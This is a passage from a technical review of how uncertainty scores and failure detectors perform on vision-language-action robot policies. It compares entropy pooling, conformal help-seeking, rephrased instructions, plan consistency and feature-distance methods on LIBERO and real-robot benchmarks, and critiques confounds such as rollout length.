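Policies fail in different ways. In the LIBERO rollouts of *SAFE*, pi-0-FAST fails mainly because its predicted actions become unstable and move the arm into strange positions and out of the camera's view. In most of OpenVLA's failed rollouts, the robot freezes partway through the task or shakes around one position.

These patterns could help explain why sampling works better on pi-0-FAST. Unstable movement may come from a wide distribution, with successive commands drawn from different parts of it. A frozen arm may instead come from a policy that repeatedly assigns high probability to the same tiny movement. That movement barely changes the camera image, so the next input and output are almost the same. This loop can continue until time runs out, and ten samples would agree at every step.

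The scores on unseen tasks fit this account. Position variance, rotation variance and cluster entropy all have much higher AUROCs on pi-0-FAST than on OpenVLA. For rotation variance, the scores are 0.77 and 0.55. On seen tasks, OpenVLA's mean negative log-probability was slightly lower in failed rollouts than in successful ones, as we might expect if the arm had stopped moving while the model assigned high probability to its actions.

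This link is an inference, because *SAFE* doesn't report scores for each type of failure, and there are good reasons to doubt it. An arm can move erratically even if the samples agree at every step, since the policy may confidently give a very different command for each new image. The AUROCs also exclude every step beyond the length of a task's shortest rollout, so some of the freezing and instability may happen too late to affect them.

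In LIBERO, the internal features of pi-0's failed rollouts gather in one region, as they do for pi-0-FAST. But position and rotation variance reach only 0.55 and 0.61 on pi-0, so similar features in failed rollouts don't guarantee that sampling will detect the failures. OpenVLA and pi-0-FAST also differ in token format and number of actions per plan, which confounds the comparison between them. A better test would sort a single policy's failures into frozen, unstable and missed-grasp groups, then compare each group's scores with those of successful rollouts at the same stage of the task.

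### Robots that choose among worded plans

Uncertainty scores are easier to interpret when a robot chooses between plans written in words. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that uses this format to decide when a robot should ask a person for help.

A language model receives a description of the scene, the user's instruction and a few worked examples. It writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds option E for a step not on the list. The model then chooses a letter, and the program reads the probability of each letter. Because the model predicts only one token, the length and wording of a plan don't distort its score. Ren and colleagues found that calibrating on the probability of the whole written plan worked poorly.

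Conformal prediction uses these probabilities to make a shortlist of options. For each calibration scenario, someone marks the correct option, and the program records one minus the probability that the model gave it. One minus a high quantile of these numbers is the lowest probability an option needs to be on the shortlist. The shortlist should then include the correct option in at least a chosen share of new scenarios, such as 85%, provided they come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios.

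Suppose the calibration sets 0.3 as the minimum probability for an option to stay on the shortlist, and the user says, "Place the bowl in the microwave." If the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both stay on the shortlist, and the robot asks which to use. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl stays, and the robot uses it without asking.

Plans with several steps need a guarantee that covers the whole sequence, so Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest probability given to any correct step in the plan, much as a rollout alarm uses the largest deviation at any time. They used 400 calibration scenarios and report that their method, KnowNo, needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

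KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan. A separate controller carries out the plan, so the guarantee extends to task success only if the controller works and the person answers the robot's questions correctly. The uncertainty score does not reflect the risk that the robot chooses the right bowl and then drops it.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) present uncertainty-aware policy steering, a method that turns a robot's possible actions into a list of options. The method draws ten action sequences from a policy. A network called a world model predicts the camera images that each sequence would produce, and a VLM describes each predicted result in words, for example "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The program groups identical descriptions, keeps one from each group as an option, and adds "none of the above".

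If the conformal shortlist contains a single action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to correct its movement.

Actions have no equivalent of the entailment test that groups text answers by meaning, but grouping actions by their predicted results comes close. Routes to the left and right of an obstacle can both get the description "the cup is in the bin", while two nearby grasps can get different descriptions.

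Yuan and colleagues compared their method with one that requests help when several policies disagree about the action. The figures give the average share of a rollout's steps in which a person intervened, with each question counted as one step:

| Test | Uncertainty-aware steering | Help when policies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup in a bin | 6% | 16% |
| Inserting a block in a hole | 5% | 26% |
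| Simulated nut on a peg | 6% | 27% |

This fits the idea that much disagreement between actions is harmless. But the rates depend on the threshold for disagreement, and fewer interventions don't necessarily mean better detection of failures.

Using words was not enough to make the probabilities reliable. When Yuan and colleagues asked the VLM directly for the likelihood of each option, it was often overconfident, especially when the instruction was ambiguous or no sample would work. They got better results when they first had it list possible meanings of the instruction, with a probability for each, and then rate the options under each meaning. Calibrated questions raised the success rate on ambiguous cup instructions from 50% with an uncalibrated VLM to 65%, a gain of only three trials out of 20.

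KnowNo and policy steering show that uncertainty about a robot's next step can be useful when the options differ in meaning and a person can say which one is right. They don't show that action scores are weak because of their output format, since several other things differ too. KnowNo measures uncertainty about what the user wants, while *SAFE* tests whether the robot completes the task. A plan in words involves a few decisions instead of hundreds of motor commands, and its probabilities come from a general-purpose model instead of one fine-tuned on demonstrations. KnowNo and policy steering also need labelled calibration scenarios, and policy steering needs a trained world model.

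Researchers could isolate the effect of format by taking one policy's rollouts and computing the entropy of the same ten samples twice, grouping them first by distance and then by described outcome. If grouping by described outcome gave a clearly higher AUROC, the lack of a meaning-based test would explain much of why the signal weakens on actions.

### The case that the signal is there

The opposing view is that a policy's outputs contain a useful uncertainty signal, but the usual scores combine it poorly across steps or fail to extract it. For example, averaging over hundreds of steps can hide a short spike in entropy during a grasp.

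The strongest evidence for this view comes from Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network on token outputs and raised the AUROC on OpenVLA's unseen tasks from 0.56 to 0.73. Valle and colleagues also found that simple scores correlate with expert judgements, which suggests that these scores contain some information about how well a robot moves, though only among successful rollouts.

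*VLA-FAIL* (2026) offers weaker support from another kind of score, which measures how far a policy's internal features are from those in its training data. The score worked better with separate statistics for each token position. On a drawer task, using one set of statistics for all positions worsened a detection measure from 0.19 to 0.24. The paper suggests that actions further in the future are harder to predict and so involve different features. Entropy could also vary with position, so a value of 1 nat might be normal for the fortieth action in a chunk but a warning sign for the second.

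A useful next test would be to retrain the recurrent network with only the entropy of each token as input, so that it couldn't rely on which action the robot was about to take. If it performed about as well, the entropies would contain the signal and the problem would be how to pool them. If performance fell to near 0.5, the original network must have relied on something else. To support a training-free score, a pooling rule fixed in advance would also have to separate failed from successful attempts at the same unseen task, on several policies.

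Showing that the signal is wrongly elicited would require an experiment that keeps the policy and rollouts the same and changes only how it obtains alternative actions, for instance by slightly perturbing the weights instead of sampling again. A clear gain in AUROC would show that the policy's uncertainty was measurable but ordinary sampling had missed it. The weak results in *SAFE* don't rule this out, because all of its sampling scores used repeated draws from unchanged weights and inputs.

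## Changing how token scores are pooled over time and joints

Averaging may hide any sign of failure in OpenVLA's token probabilities. In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a failed rollout can have low entropy at nearly every step, with a short spike around the moment it goes wrong, while a successful rollout can have long stretches of high entropy from harmless small adjustments. The successful rollout may then have the higher mean entropy and be ranked as riskier. They call this the "averaging trap" and propose three changes to the pooling, none of which alters the token entropy itself.

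### Three changes to the mean

Let H(t,d) be the entropy of the token for component d of the action at step t. The "joints" here are the seven components of OpenVLA's action, not physical joints of the arm.

The first change averages entropy over the seven components to get one value per step, e(t), then takes the highest average over any w consecutive steps:

Window score = max over t of (1/w) [e(t) + e(t+1) + … + e(t+w−1)]

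Suppose a failed rollout of 300 steps has an entropy of 1.0 nat at every step except 20 consecutive steps at 3.0, and a successful rollout stays at 1.2 throughout. Their means are 1.13 and 1.20, so the successful rollout looks riskier. If we instead score each rollout by its highest mean over any 60-step window, the scores are 1.67 and 1.20, and the failed rollout correctly looks riskier. A one-step window would give the maximum, and a window as long as the rollout would give the mean.

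The second change weights each entropy by α if that component of the command has just changed sign, for instance from forward to backward, and by 1 − α if it hasn't. At α = 0.9, entropy during a reversal counts nine times as much as entropy during steady movement. Tang and colleagues reason that shaking often comes before a failure.

A change of sign is a crude measure of shaking because a reversal from +0.1 mm to −0.1 mm counts as much as one from +10 mm to −10 mm. The weighting can also separate rollouts that have the same entropy. If the entropy were H everywhere, the average weighted score at α = 0.9 would be H × (0.1 + 0.8q), where q is the share of commands that change sign. Raising q from 10% to 30% would nearly double the score. Comparing the weighted score with a simple count of sign changes would show how much the entropy adds, but the published comparisons don't include this.

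The third change replaces the plain average over components with a weighted sum:

e(t) = Σ β(d) × α(t,d) × H(t,d)

Here α(t,d) is the sign-change weight and β(d) is a fixed weight between 1 and 10 for each component. Bayesian optimisation chooses the seven values of β together with w and α. It tries some settings, models how the AUROC depends on them, and uses that model to pick what to try next. Tang and colleagues say that about 50 labelled rollouts and fewer than 50 rounds are typically enough, which takes under five minutes on one graphics card.

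The fitted version uses nine numbers chosen to separate labelled failures from successes. It is therefore tuned to the labels much more heavily than a score with one adjustable setting, and is close to a small learned detector.

### Results on the four LIBERO suites

Tang and colleagues ran OpenVLA 500 times on each suite, tuned on half of the rollouts and tested on the other half. The policy succeeded in 79.6% of rollouts on Spatial, 68.0% on Object, 76.2% on Goal and 54.2% on LIBERO-10. These are the AUROCs on the test halves:

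| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Sign-change weights only | 0.847 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.508 |
| Highest window mean | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Windows and sign-change weights | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| All three, fitted on the same suite | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |
| All three, fitted on Spatial | – | 0.780 | 0.819 | 0.715 |

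Mean entropy does well on Spatial, so averaging doesn't always fail. Its score of 0.468 on LIBERO-10 is consistent with the near-chance results that *SAFE* reports for the same policy and suite.

Windows account for most of the improvement, with gains of 0.20 or more on Object, Goal and LIBERO-10. Sign-change weights then add about 0.04 on LIBERO-10 and 0.01 or less elsewhere. Fitting adds another 0.10 on LIBERO-10 but reduces the result on Goal by 0.03.

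A higher AUROC didn't always mean a more accurate alarm. On Object, the fitted version had the highest AUROC, but with a threshold chosen on the tuning half, it classified 69.2% of test rollouts correctly, compared with 74.4% for mean entropy.

Because Tang and colleagues split the rollouts rather than the tasks, both halves probably contain the same tasks. The last row of the table is a harder test because it applies settings fitted on Spatial to the other suites. All three results comfortably beat the mean, but compared with the simple window score, they are less than 0.02 higher on Object and LIBERO-10 and about 0.02 lower on Goal. The jump to 0.838 on LIBERO-10 seems to depend on having labelled failures from that suite.

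### Short spikes or long stretches

Tang and colleagues tried pooling with the plain maximum, the average of the highest 5% of values, and a smoothed maximum. All three consistently did worse than the mean. They attribute this to brief, harmless spikes that also occur in successful rollouts. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that a short spike is a poor sign of failure.

The best windows are also long. On LIBERO-10, the AUROC rose quickly as the window grew from 10 to 50 steps, then levelled off between 50 and 90 steps, which Tang and colleagues give as 2.5 to 4.5 seconds. The fitted windows were 93 steps on Spatial, 62 on Object, 72 on Goal and 100 on LIBERO-10, the longest the search allowed.

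Tang and colleagues don't give their limits on rollout length. *LIBERO Evaluation*, part of the documentation for RLinf, a software framework for training robot policies, recommends limits of at least 220 steps per rollout on Spatial and 520 on LIBERO-10. With a 220-step limit, the Spatial window would cover 42% of a failed rollout.

The results therefore point to several seconds of raised entropy, which fits better with how OpenVLA tends to fail. An arm that freezes or shakes mid-task does not recover before time runs out. Other mistakes can also have long aftermaths. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) describes defective demonstrations in which the arm drops a bowl at step 199 on average and keeps moving until step 500, so about 60% of a typical recording comes after the drop.

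A long window also delays the alarm. Tang and colleagues suggest using the score to stop a robot before it drops something, but a 70-step window needs about 3.5 seconds of data to produce its first value, and a sudden spike raises the average only gradually. They report accuracy and AUROC, which don't measure whether the alarm would sound in time.

It is unclear whether the test data influenced the fixed window lengths. Tang and colleagues say they tuned on the training half, and their description of the fitted version is consistent with this. For the simpler versions, the results table lists "best" settings of 60 or 70 steps, and the published sweeps over window length show AUROC on the test half. Choosing a window from those sweeps would inflate the result somewhat. But any length from 50 to 90 steps gives a similar AUROC on LIBERO-10, so this choice is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.23.

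### What the fitted settings suggest

The optimiser chose these values:

| Suite | Window (steps) | α | Components given the highest weight, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 93 | 0.95 | Vertical movement, gripper |
| Object | 62 | 0.05 | Pitch, gripper |
| Goal | 72 | 0.05 | Pitch, gripper |
| LIBERO-10 | 100 | 0.95 | Vertical movement, gripper |

On Object and Goal, the fitted α of 0.05 gives entropy during a reversal one nineteenth the weight of entropy during steady movement, even though the weighting was meant to emphasise shaking. The Spatial settings, which give reversals more weight, work nearly as well on Object and slightly better on Goal, so rollouts from these two suites probably provide little evidence about which kind of movement should count more. Tang and colleagues take the transfer results as support for emphasising shaking, but the evidence for that comes mainly from LIBERO-10.

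A policy may also fail without shaking. *FailureSpot* (2026), a study of how to detect when a VLA starts to fail, describes failures in which successive action chunks stay very similar. It reports that different policies tend to fail in different ways, so a weight fitted to OpenVLA's failures may not suit another policy.

The high gripper weight on all four suites fits the earlier finding that gripper variance alone separates rollouts about as well as full action variance. However, the size of a weight depends on the scale of the entropy it multiplies. If the model divides its probability between one bin for open and one for closed, the gripper's entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats, while a movement token's can reach 5.55. A weight of 10 may do little more than put the two entropies on the same scale. Scoring rollouts by gripper entropy alone would be a simple test that needs no fitted weights.

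### How rollout length can imitate a signal

Failed LIBERO rollouts run longer than successful ones, so *SAFE* cuts all rollouts of a task to the same length. Tang and colleagues do not describe doing this, and the switch from a mean to a maximum makes the omission more serious.

Suppose entropy is unrelated to failure. A successful rollout has four separate windows, a failed one has nine, and all 13 window scores are independent draws from the same distribution. Each window is equally likely to have the highest score, so the highest score belongs to the failed rollout in 9 of 13 comparisons. Ranking rollouts by their highest window score would therefore give an AUROC of 0.69, even though the scores contain no information about failure.

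The mean does not have this advantage. If the noise is symmetric, averaging nine values gives a less variable result than averaging four, but not a higher one on average, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. Switching from the mean to the highest window could therefore appear to improve the AUROC only because the sequences differ in length.

This example does not estimate the effect in Tang and colleagues' results, because their windows overlap, neighbouring steps resemble each other, and the number of windows varies between rollouts. Their tests also give some evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. A maximum over single steps should benefit from extra length too, but it did worse than the mean. That evidence isn't conclusive, because the highest single-step entropies might occur at moments such as a grasp, which every successful rollout reaches but some failed ones don't.

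The problem can be large in practice. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial and pooled four measures of disagreement between actions, using the highest sliding-window mean as their natural choice. The policy planned a median of 13 times in successful rollouts and 28 times in failed ones, and length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1. The four measures had AUROCs of 0.84 to 1.00 over whole rollouts, but 0.44 to 0.63 over the first five plans, which every rollout completed, and none of these early results was clearly different from guessing.

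Only 14 of those 500 rollouts failed, and cutting them so short also removed any warning that came later. Li, Tan and colleagues didn't test token entropy, so we can't use their figures to estimate how far Tang and colleagues' AUROCs would fall. But the figures do show that this kind of pooling can look excellent on LIBERO for the wrong reason.

The transfer between suites doesn't show whether the score benefits from failed episodes being longer. All four suites end an episode at success, so a score that benefited from this length difference on Spatial would also benefit from it on Object, Goal and LIBERO-10.

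A fair test would cut the recordings within each task to equal length, late enough to include the mistakes, and recompute the window scores. For the dropped bowls, cutting every recording at step 324 lowered the AUROC of a measure based on length from 1 to 0.5, while still including 91% of the drops. Li, Tan and colleagues suggest instead comparing only the rollouts still running at a given step. This allows for late warnings, but the successes still running at that point are unusually slow ones.

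### A network that reads the token scores in order

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small transformer instead of choosing a better formula. The transformer decides from token uncertainty when a robot should ask for help. They used pi-0-FAST, fine-tuned for an xArm7 robot in a toy kitchen.

For each token in a planned chunk of actions, the network receives the entropy, the negative log-probability and two measures computed from the largest logits. One of these is meant to capture what the policy hasn't learned:

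Epistemic score = K / Σ (logit + 1), summed over the K largest logits

The score is 2/5, or 0.40, for logits of 2 and 1, and 0.08 for logits of 12 and 11, although softmax gives the same probabilities (0.73 and 0.27) in both cases. The score therefore keeps information that softmax discards. This information may not measure ignorance, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the usual training loss.

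The network isn't given the tokens themselves, so this setup is close to the test proposed earlier, in which a network would receive only entropies. But the network may be able to infer how many tokens a chunk took. That number depends on how well the movement compresses, so it could still give the network some information about the movement.

Karli and colleagues trained one version on strong labels and another on weak ones. For the strong labels, an expert marked each step as needing help if the planned action wouldn't advance the task. The weak labels gave only the outcome of each rollout. To learn from those, the second version pools its step values ℓ(t) with a smoothed maximum:

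Rollout value = (1/6) ln Σ exp(6 ℓ(t))

One very suspicious step can therefore mark a whole rollout as a failure. The sum also grows with the number of steps. If every step had the same value, tripling the number of steps would raise the result by (ln 3)/6, or about 0.18.

The main dataset has 160 rollouts of four kitchen tasks. Another 469 rollouts use the same tasks with changed positions and new objects. Karli and colleagues set conformal thresholds on entropy and on perplexity as baselines, aiming to miss at most 20% of the cases that needed help.

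The balanced accuracies below are estimates from the published accuracy, precision and recall. Both networks were trained on the main dataset, and the entropy threshold was set using the same kind of label as the test.

| Test | Network, strong labels | Network, weak labels | Entropy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needing help, same conditions | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Steps needing help, changed conditions | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
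| Failed rollouts, same conditions | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Failed rollouts, changed conditions | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The strongly trained network is much better at finding the steps where the robot needs help. For whole rollouts under familiar conditions, applying a single threshold to the highest step entropy works almost as well as either network. Each test fold under those conditions has only about 16 rollouts, so the small differences are unreliable. The networks outperform the threshold more clearly when positions and objects change.

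Under familiar conditions, the weakly trained network found only 18.5% of the steps that needed help, probably because its labels didn't mark where the trouble began. It also asked for help much less often in the timing test, at 0.12 times per successful rollout, compared with 0.71 for the strongly trained version and 0.46 for the entropy threshold. In failed rollouts, it first asked at step 7.9 on average, compared with step 5.6 for the strongly trained version.

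Karli and colleagues also tested the networks on 500 LIBERO-10 rollouts from a separately fine-tuned pi-0-FAST. A network trained on strong labels from all 629 kitchen rollouts classified 82% of the LIBERO rollouts correctly, and one trained on LIBERO outcomes classified 94% correctly. The first result is encouraging because the robot, tasks and policy weights differ from those in training. But they don't report correcting either result for rollout length, and failed rollouts are longer, which gives a network more chances to trigger a request for help.

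Karli and colleagues' results suggest that reducing a chunk's tokens to one average loses information. The results provide little evidence about how uncertainty develops during a rollout, because the transformer models patterns among the tokens of one planning step and the smoothed maximum does not depend on the order of the steps. Their conclusion that uncertainty in VLAs has to be modelled over time is therefore broader than their design supports.

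Even the loss from averaging is hard to measure here, because the network has three advantages over the entropy threshold: extra features, training on labelled steps and access to separate tokens. Comparing the network with a simple classifier trained on the mean and maximum of the same four features, with the same labels, would isolate the effect of access to separate tokens. Shuffling the tokens within each step before training the network would show whether their order matters.

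## Changing what is compared: inputs, weights and successive plans

Pooling rules can only combine the outputs of one pass through a policy. Several groups instead measure how much the outputs change when they reword the instruction or alter the policy's weights, or how much each plan differs from the one before it. Altering the weights also tests the earlier suggestion that resampling does badly because it misses what a policy hasn't learned.

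### Rewording the instruction

A policy's confidence changes with the wording of an instruction, even when the requested movement is the same, as in "pick up the black bowl" and "lift the black bowl." Zollo and Zemel try to average out this effect. GPT-4o-mini writes 20 rewordings of each instruction, and the policy predicts a first action for each one. The method averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens within each action, then averages the 20 results to get a confidence score. The robot still acts on the original instruction. The score needs no labels or training, but the policy has to make 20 extra predictions before the robot moves.

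The next table gives results for four token-based policies on LIBERO, with 500 trials per row. The last column, calculated from the published success rates, is the Brier score from always predicting the policy's overall success rate on that suite.

| Policy and suite | Calibration error, original wording | Calibration error, 20 rewordings | Brier score, original wording | Brier score, 20 rewordings | Brier score, constant forecast |
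|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

Rewording clearly improves OpenVLA's calibration but does little for the other three policies. On Brier score, however, the constant forecast beats the averaged confidence in five of the six rows, even though it is the same for every trial. The constant is set with hindsight, but a confidence score that separated good trials from bad ones should still beat it.

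OpenVLA may have gained because unfamiliar wording lowers token probabilities in every trial. For an overconfident policy, that alone would bring average confidence closer to the success rate, and subtracting a fixed amount might work as well. UniVLA's results are consistent with this explanation. UniVLA succeeded in 97% of trials, so its error of 16 points must come mostly from too little confidence, and rewording barely reduced that error. Zollo and Zemel don't report AUROC, so their results don't show whether rewording improves the ranking of trials.

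The method also averages confidence and discards the predicted actions instead of measuring how much they disagree. OpenVLA chose the same movement token as under the original wording only 50% to 65% of the time, and the average difference in movement was three to six bins. Its gripper command matched in over 99% of cases. A disagreement score based on these actions would need no further passes, but these experiments did not test whether it predicts failure.

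#### Confidence during a rollout

Most of these measurements use the confidence before the first action. When Zollo and Zemel followed OpenVLA's confidence through whole rollouts, calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between successful and failed rollouts was usually widest near the middle.

The decline towards the end fits the earlier point that a policy can stay confident in its next movement after the task has gone wrong, for example when a bottle has fallen over.

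But the step that counts as "halfway" depends on the rollout's length. If a successful rollout ends after 120 steps and a failed one runs to a limit of 220, their midpoints are steps 60 and 110. A robot can't know the midpoint before the rollout ends, and Zollo and Zemel present this analysis as a diagnostic, not as an alarm to use during a rollout.

When confidence was averaged over the rollout so far, the Brier score kept improving as the rollout went on, but the calibration error generally grew. The averages separated failures from successes better, but even the lowest were far too high to read as probabilities of success.

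#### A separate curve for each action component

Ordinary Platt scaling fits one S-shaped curve to the overall confidence. Zollo and Zemel instead fit one curve to each component of the action and average the results:

Confidence = (1/D) Σ σ(α_d p_d + β_d)

Here p_d is the probability of the token chosen for component d, D is the number of components, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). OpenVLA has seven components, so the method fits 14 numbers to labelled successes and failures. Zollo and Zemel used 100 rollouts for fitting and 400 for testing, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits.

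The calibration errors of individual components differed by up to a factor of two. Separate curves consistently gave a lower overall error than a single curve, by almost 20% in some cases. No component was consistently the best or worst calibrated, so the fitted values probably won't carry over to another policy or suite.

Separate curves can also change the ranking of rollouts, which a single rising curve can't. If the fitted α were large for the gripper and near zero for everything else, the score would depend almost entirely on the gripper. This weighting resembles the component weights that Tang and colleagues fitted to entropy, and checking whether the new ranking is better would again require AUROC.

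### Comparing successive plans

Policies that predict chunks of actions often replan before they finish a chunk. If pi-0 predicts 50 actions and the robot carries out ten before replanning, the last 40 actions of the old plan cover the same time steps as the first 40 of the new one. A large difference between them means the policy has changed its plan.

STAC, which Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the two plans as distributions. It draws many chunks each time the policy plans and measures how far the old and new samples differ over the shared period. One distance it can use is the maximum mean discrepancy:

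MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

The x samples come from the old plan and the y samples from the new one. The function k is close to 1 for similar movements and close to 0 for very different ones.

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and k is 1 for two samples on the same side and 0 otherwise. While the samples for both plans split evenly between left and right, the three means are all 0.5 and MMD² is zero. Once the robot has started to the left and every new sample goes left, the means are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so MMD² rises to 0.5 although nothing has gone wrong.

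The original STAC used 256 samples. A one-sample version compares only the plan the robot was following with the new one, so it needs no extra passes. In the obstacle example, this version has the opposite weakness, because two randomly drawn plans go to different sides half the time before the robot commits to the left. Once it has committed, the score is zero.

In *SAFE*, STAC had an AUROC of 0.85 on unseen pi-0-FAST tasks, matching the best detector in the earlier table, but only 0.48 on pi-0. Position variance showed the same pattern, and both results fit pi-0-FAST's tendency to fail by moving unstably. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so its plans never overlap and STAC can't be used on it.

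*VLA-FAIL* refines the one-sample version by accounting for the robot's speed. For each direction of movement, it divides the average difference between the two plans by the distance the new plan covers over the shared period. A difference of 5 mm counts as 0.05 if the hand is about to move 10 cm, but as 0.5 if it is about to move 1 cm. The method sets a minimum for the distance it divides by, so the score doesn't become extremely large when the robot is nearly still.

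The program averages the result over the three directions and smooths it over time:

New score = 0.9 × previous score + 0.1 × current inconsistency

A single sudden change of plan has little effect on the score, which gets more than halfway to its new level only after seven consecutive inconsistent plans. This heavy smoothing helps prevent a harmless change of route from raising an alarm, but it also makes the alarm slower.

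### Adding a distance in feature space

A policy can also fail while following a perfectly consistent plan. *VLA-FAIL* therefore adds a score for how unfamiliar the policy's internal features are. For each token position, it calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the last layer's features over the fine-tuning demonstrations. The score for new features f is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

Distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

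This gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that normally varies little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the first feature adds 0.25 to the score, and the same shift in the second adds 25.

In a flow-matching policy, the features also depend on the random noise from which the policy generates the action chunk. *VLA-FAIL* removes this variation by always computing the features from the same starting noise, and takes the highest distance over the token positions.

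The method needs the fine-tuning data, but the only labelled rollouts it needs are successful ones, used to set the alarm thresholds. Preparing the statistics took about an hour for one task. Computing both scores increased planning time by 1.3% for pi-0.5 and 2.2% for X-VLA, a flow-matching policy with 0.9 billion parameters.

*VLA-FAIL* compared the scores on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the cameras, lighting, layouts and other aspects of LIBERO, and on six real tasks with about 80 rollouts each. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. The real-robot figures are simple averages of the published results for the six tasks. "Either" is a combined score for an alarm that sounds when the plans or the features look abnormal.

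| Policy and tests | STAC, 32 samples | One-sample consistency | Feature distance | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| pi-0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| X-VLA, real robot | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| pi-0.5, real robot | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Guessing would earn a score equal to the share of rollouts that fail. That share can differ between rows, so scores are only safe to compare within a row. Failed LIBERO rollouts tend to run longer, which could raise some of the simulator scores.

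With X-VLA, STAC is nearly perfect in simulation but is the worst score on real robots. With pi-0.5, it does better on real robots than in simulation. The choice of policy alone therefore can't explain STAC's uneven results in *SAFE*. The one-sample version gives far more consistent results and needs much less computation.

*VLA-FAIL* concludes that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The average accuracies don't support this, because one-sample consistency alone scores slightly higher in all four rows. The combination does raise the alarm earlier for X-VLA in simulation. It scores 0.18, compared with 0.27 for consistency alone, on a scale where 0 means an immediate alarm and 1 means no alarm before the time limit. For pi-0.5, the two alarm times are almost equal.

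According to the paper, the combination can still miss a robot that freezes confidently or ignores its instruction. Freezing is one of OpenVLA's most common failures in LIBERO, so this limitation could matter in practice.

### The entropy of sampled movements

FIPER, the detector that Römer and colleagues proposed in 2025, also combines a score for unfamiliar inputs with one for actions, but its action score requires sampling. This score is called action-conditional entropy. The program draws several chunks, takes the hand's position at each future step, and divides the space into a grid of small cells. It then computes the entropy of the samples over the cells and combines the steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* gives a version that averages over the H steps of the chunk:

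Entropy = −(1/H) Σ_t Σ_b P_t(b) log₂ P_t(b)

P_t(b) is the share of samples in cell b at step t. The entropy of eight samples is 1 bit if they split evenly between two cells at every step, and 3 bits if each sample has its own cell.

Cell size matters as much as the cutoff does in cluster entropy. FIPER sets the cell size in advance from calibration data, while the version above sets each cell's width to 3% of the samples' range. If that range is measured separately at each step, the score no longer depends on absolute distance. Eight evenly spaced samples would all land in different cells and score 3 bits, whether they spanned 1 mm or 10 cm. This version did better in that paper's experiments, but it is a different measure from the original.

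FIPER's novelty score uses random network distillation. One small network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its outputs for observations from successful rollouts. The second network was not trained on unfamiliar observations, so its error on them tends to be larger. FIPER needs no labelled failures because this training uses only successes, but it does need a trained network.

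FIPER raises an alarm only if both the novelty and the entropy are high, while *VLA-FAIL* requires only one of its scores to be high. Suppose two independent scores each flag 60% of failures and 10% of successes. Requiring both would flag 36% of failures and 1% of successes, while accepting either would flag 84% of failures and 19% of successes. FIPER's rule therefore suits settings where false alarms are a major problem, provided that most failures raise both scores.

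In the comparison by Park and colleagues, FIPER's balanced accuracy on unseen tasks was about 0.60 for both OpenVLA and pi-0, which is better than guessing but no better overall than EigenScore or cluster entropy. One reason could be that FIPER's entropy uses only the hand's position. In *SAFE*, gripper variance predicted failure better than position variance for both policies.

### Changing the weights

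The next three methods try to estimate what the policy hasn't learned. Two compare different weights, and the third measures how well the demonstrations cover a situation.

#### Random low-rank changes

Training several large policies is expensive. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* creates variants of a single trained policy by adding a random matrix to some of its weight matrices:

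W_k = W_0 + (σ/√n) A_k B_kᵀ

W_0 is the original matrix, n is the number of inputs it takes, and σ sets the strength of the change. A_k and B_k contain random numbers and have only 64 columns each, which makes the change low-rank. For a 2,048 by 8,192 matrix, the change requires about 655,000 random numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The changes affect the vision-language part of pi-0.5, before the module that generates actions. The program draws the random matrices once per rollout. At each planning step, the original policy and its variants predict a chunk of actions from the same starting noise. The score is the variance between their predictions, averaged over the chunk and over the last five plans. The robot always follows the original policy.

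Using the same starting noise for every variant should prevent some false alarms. If left and right are both good routes, the variants will usually take the same one. But near the boundary between the two, a small change in the weights could still switch a variant to the other route.

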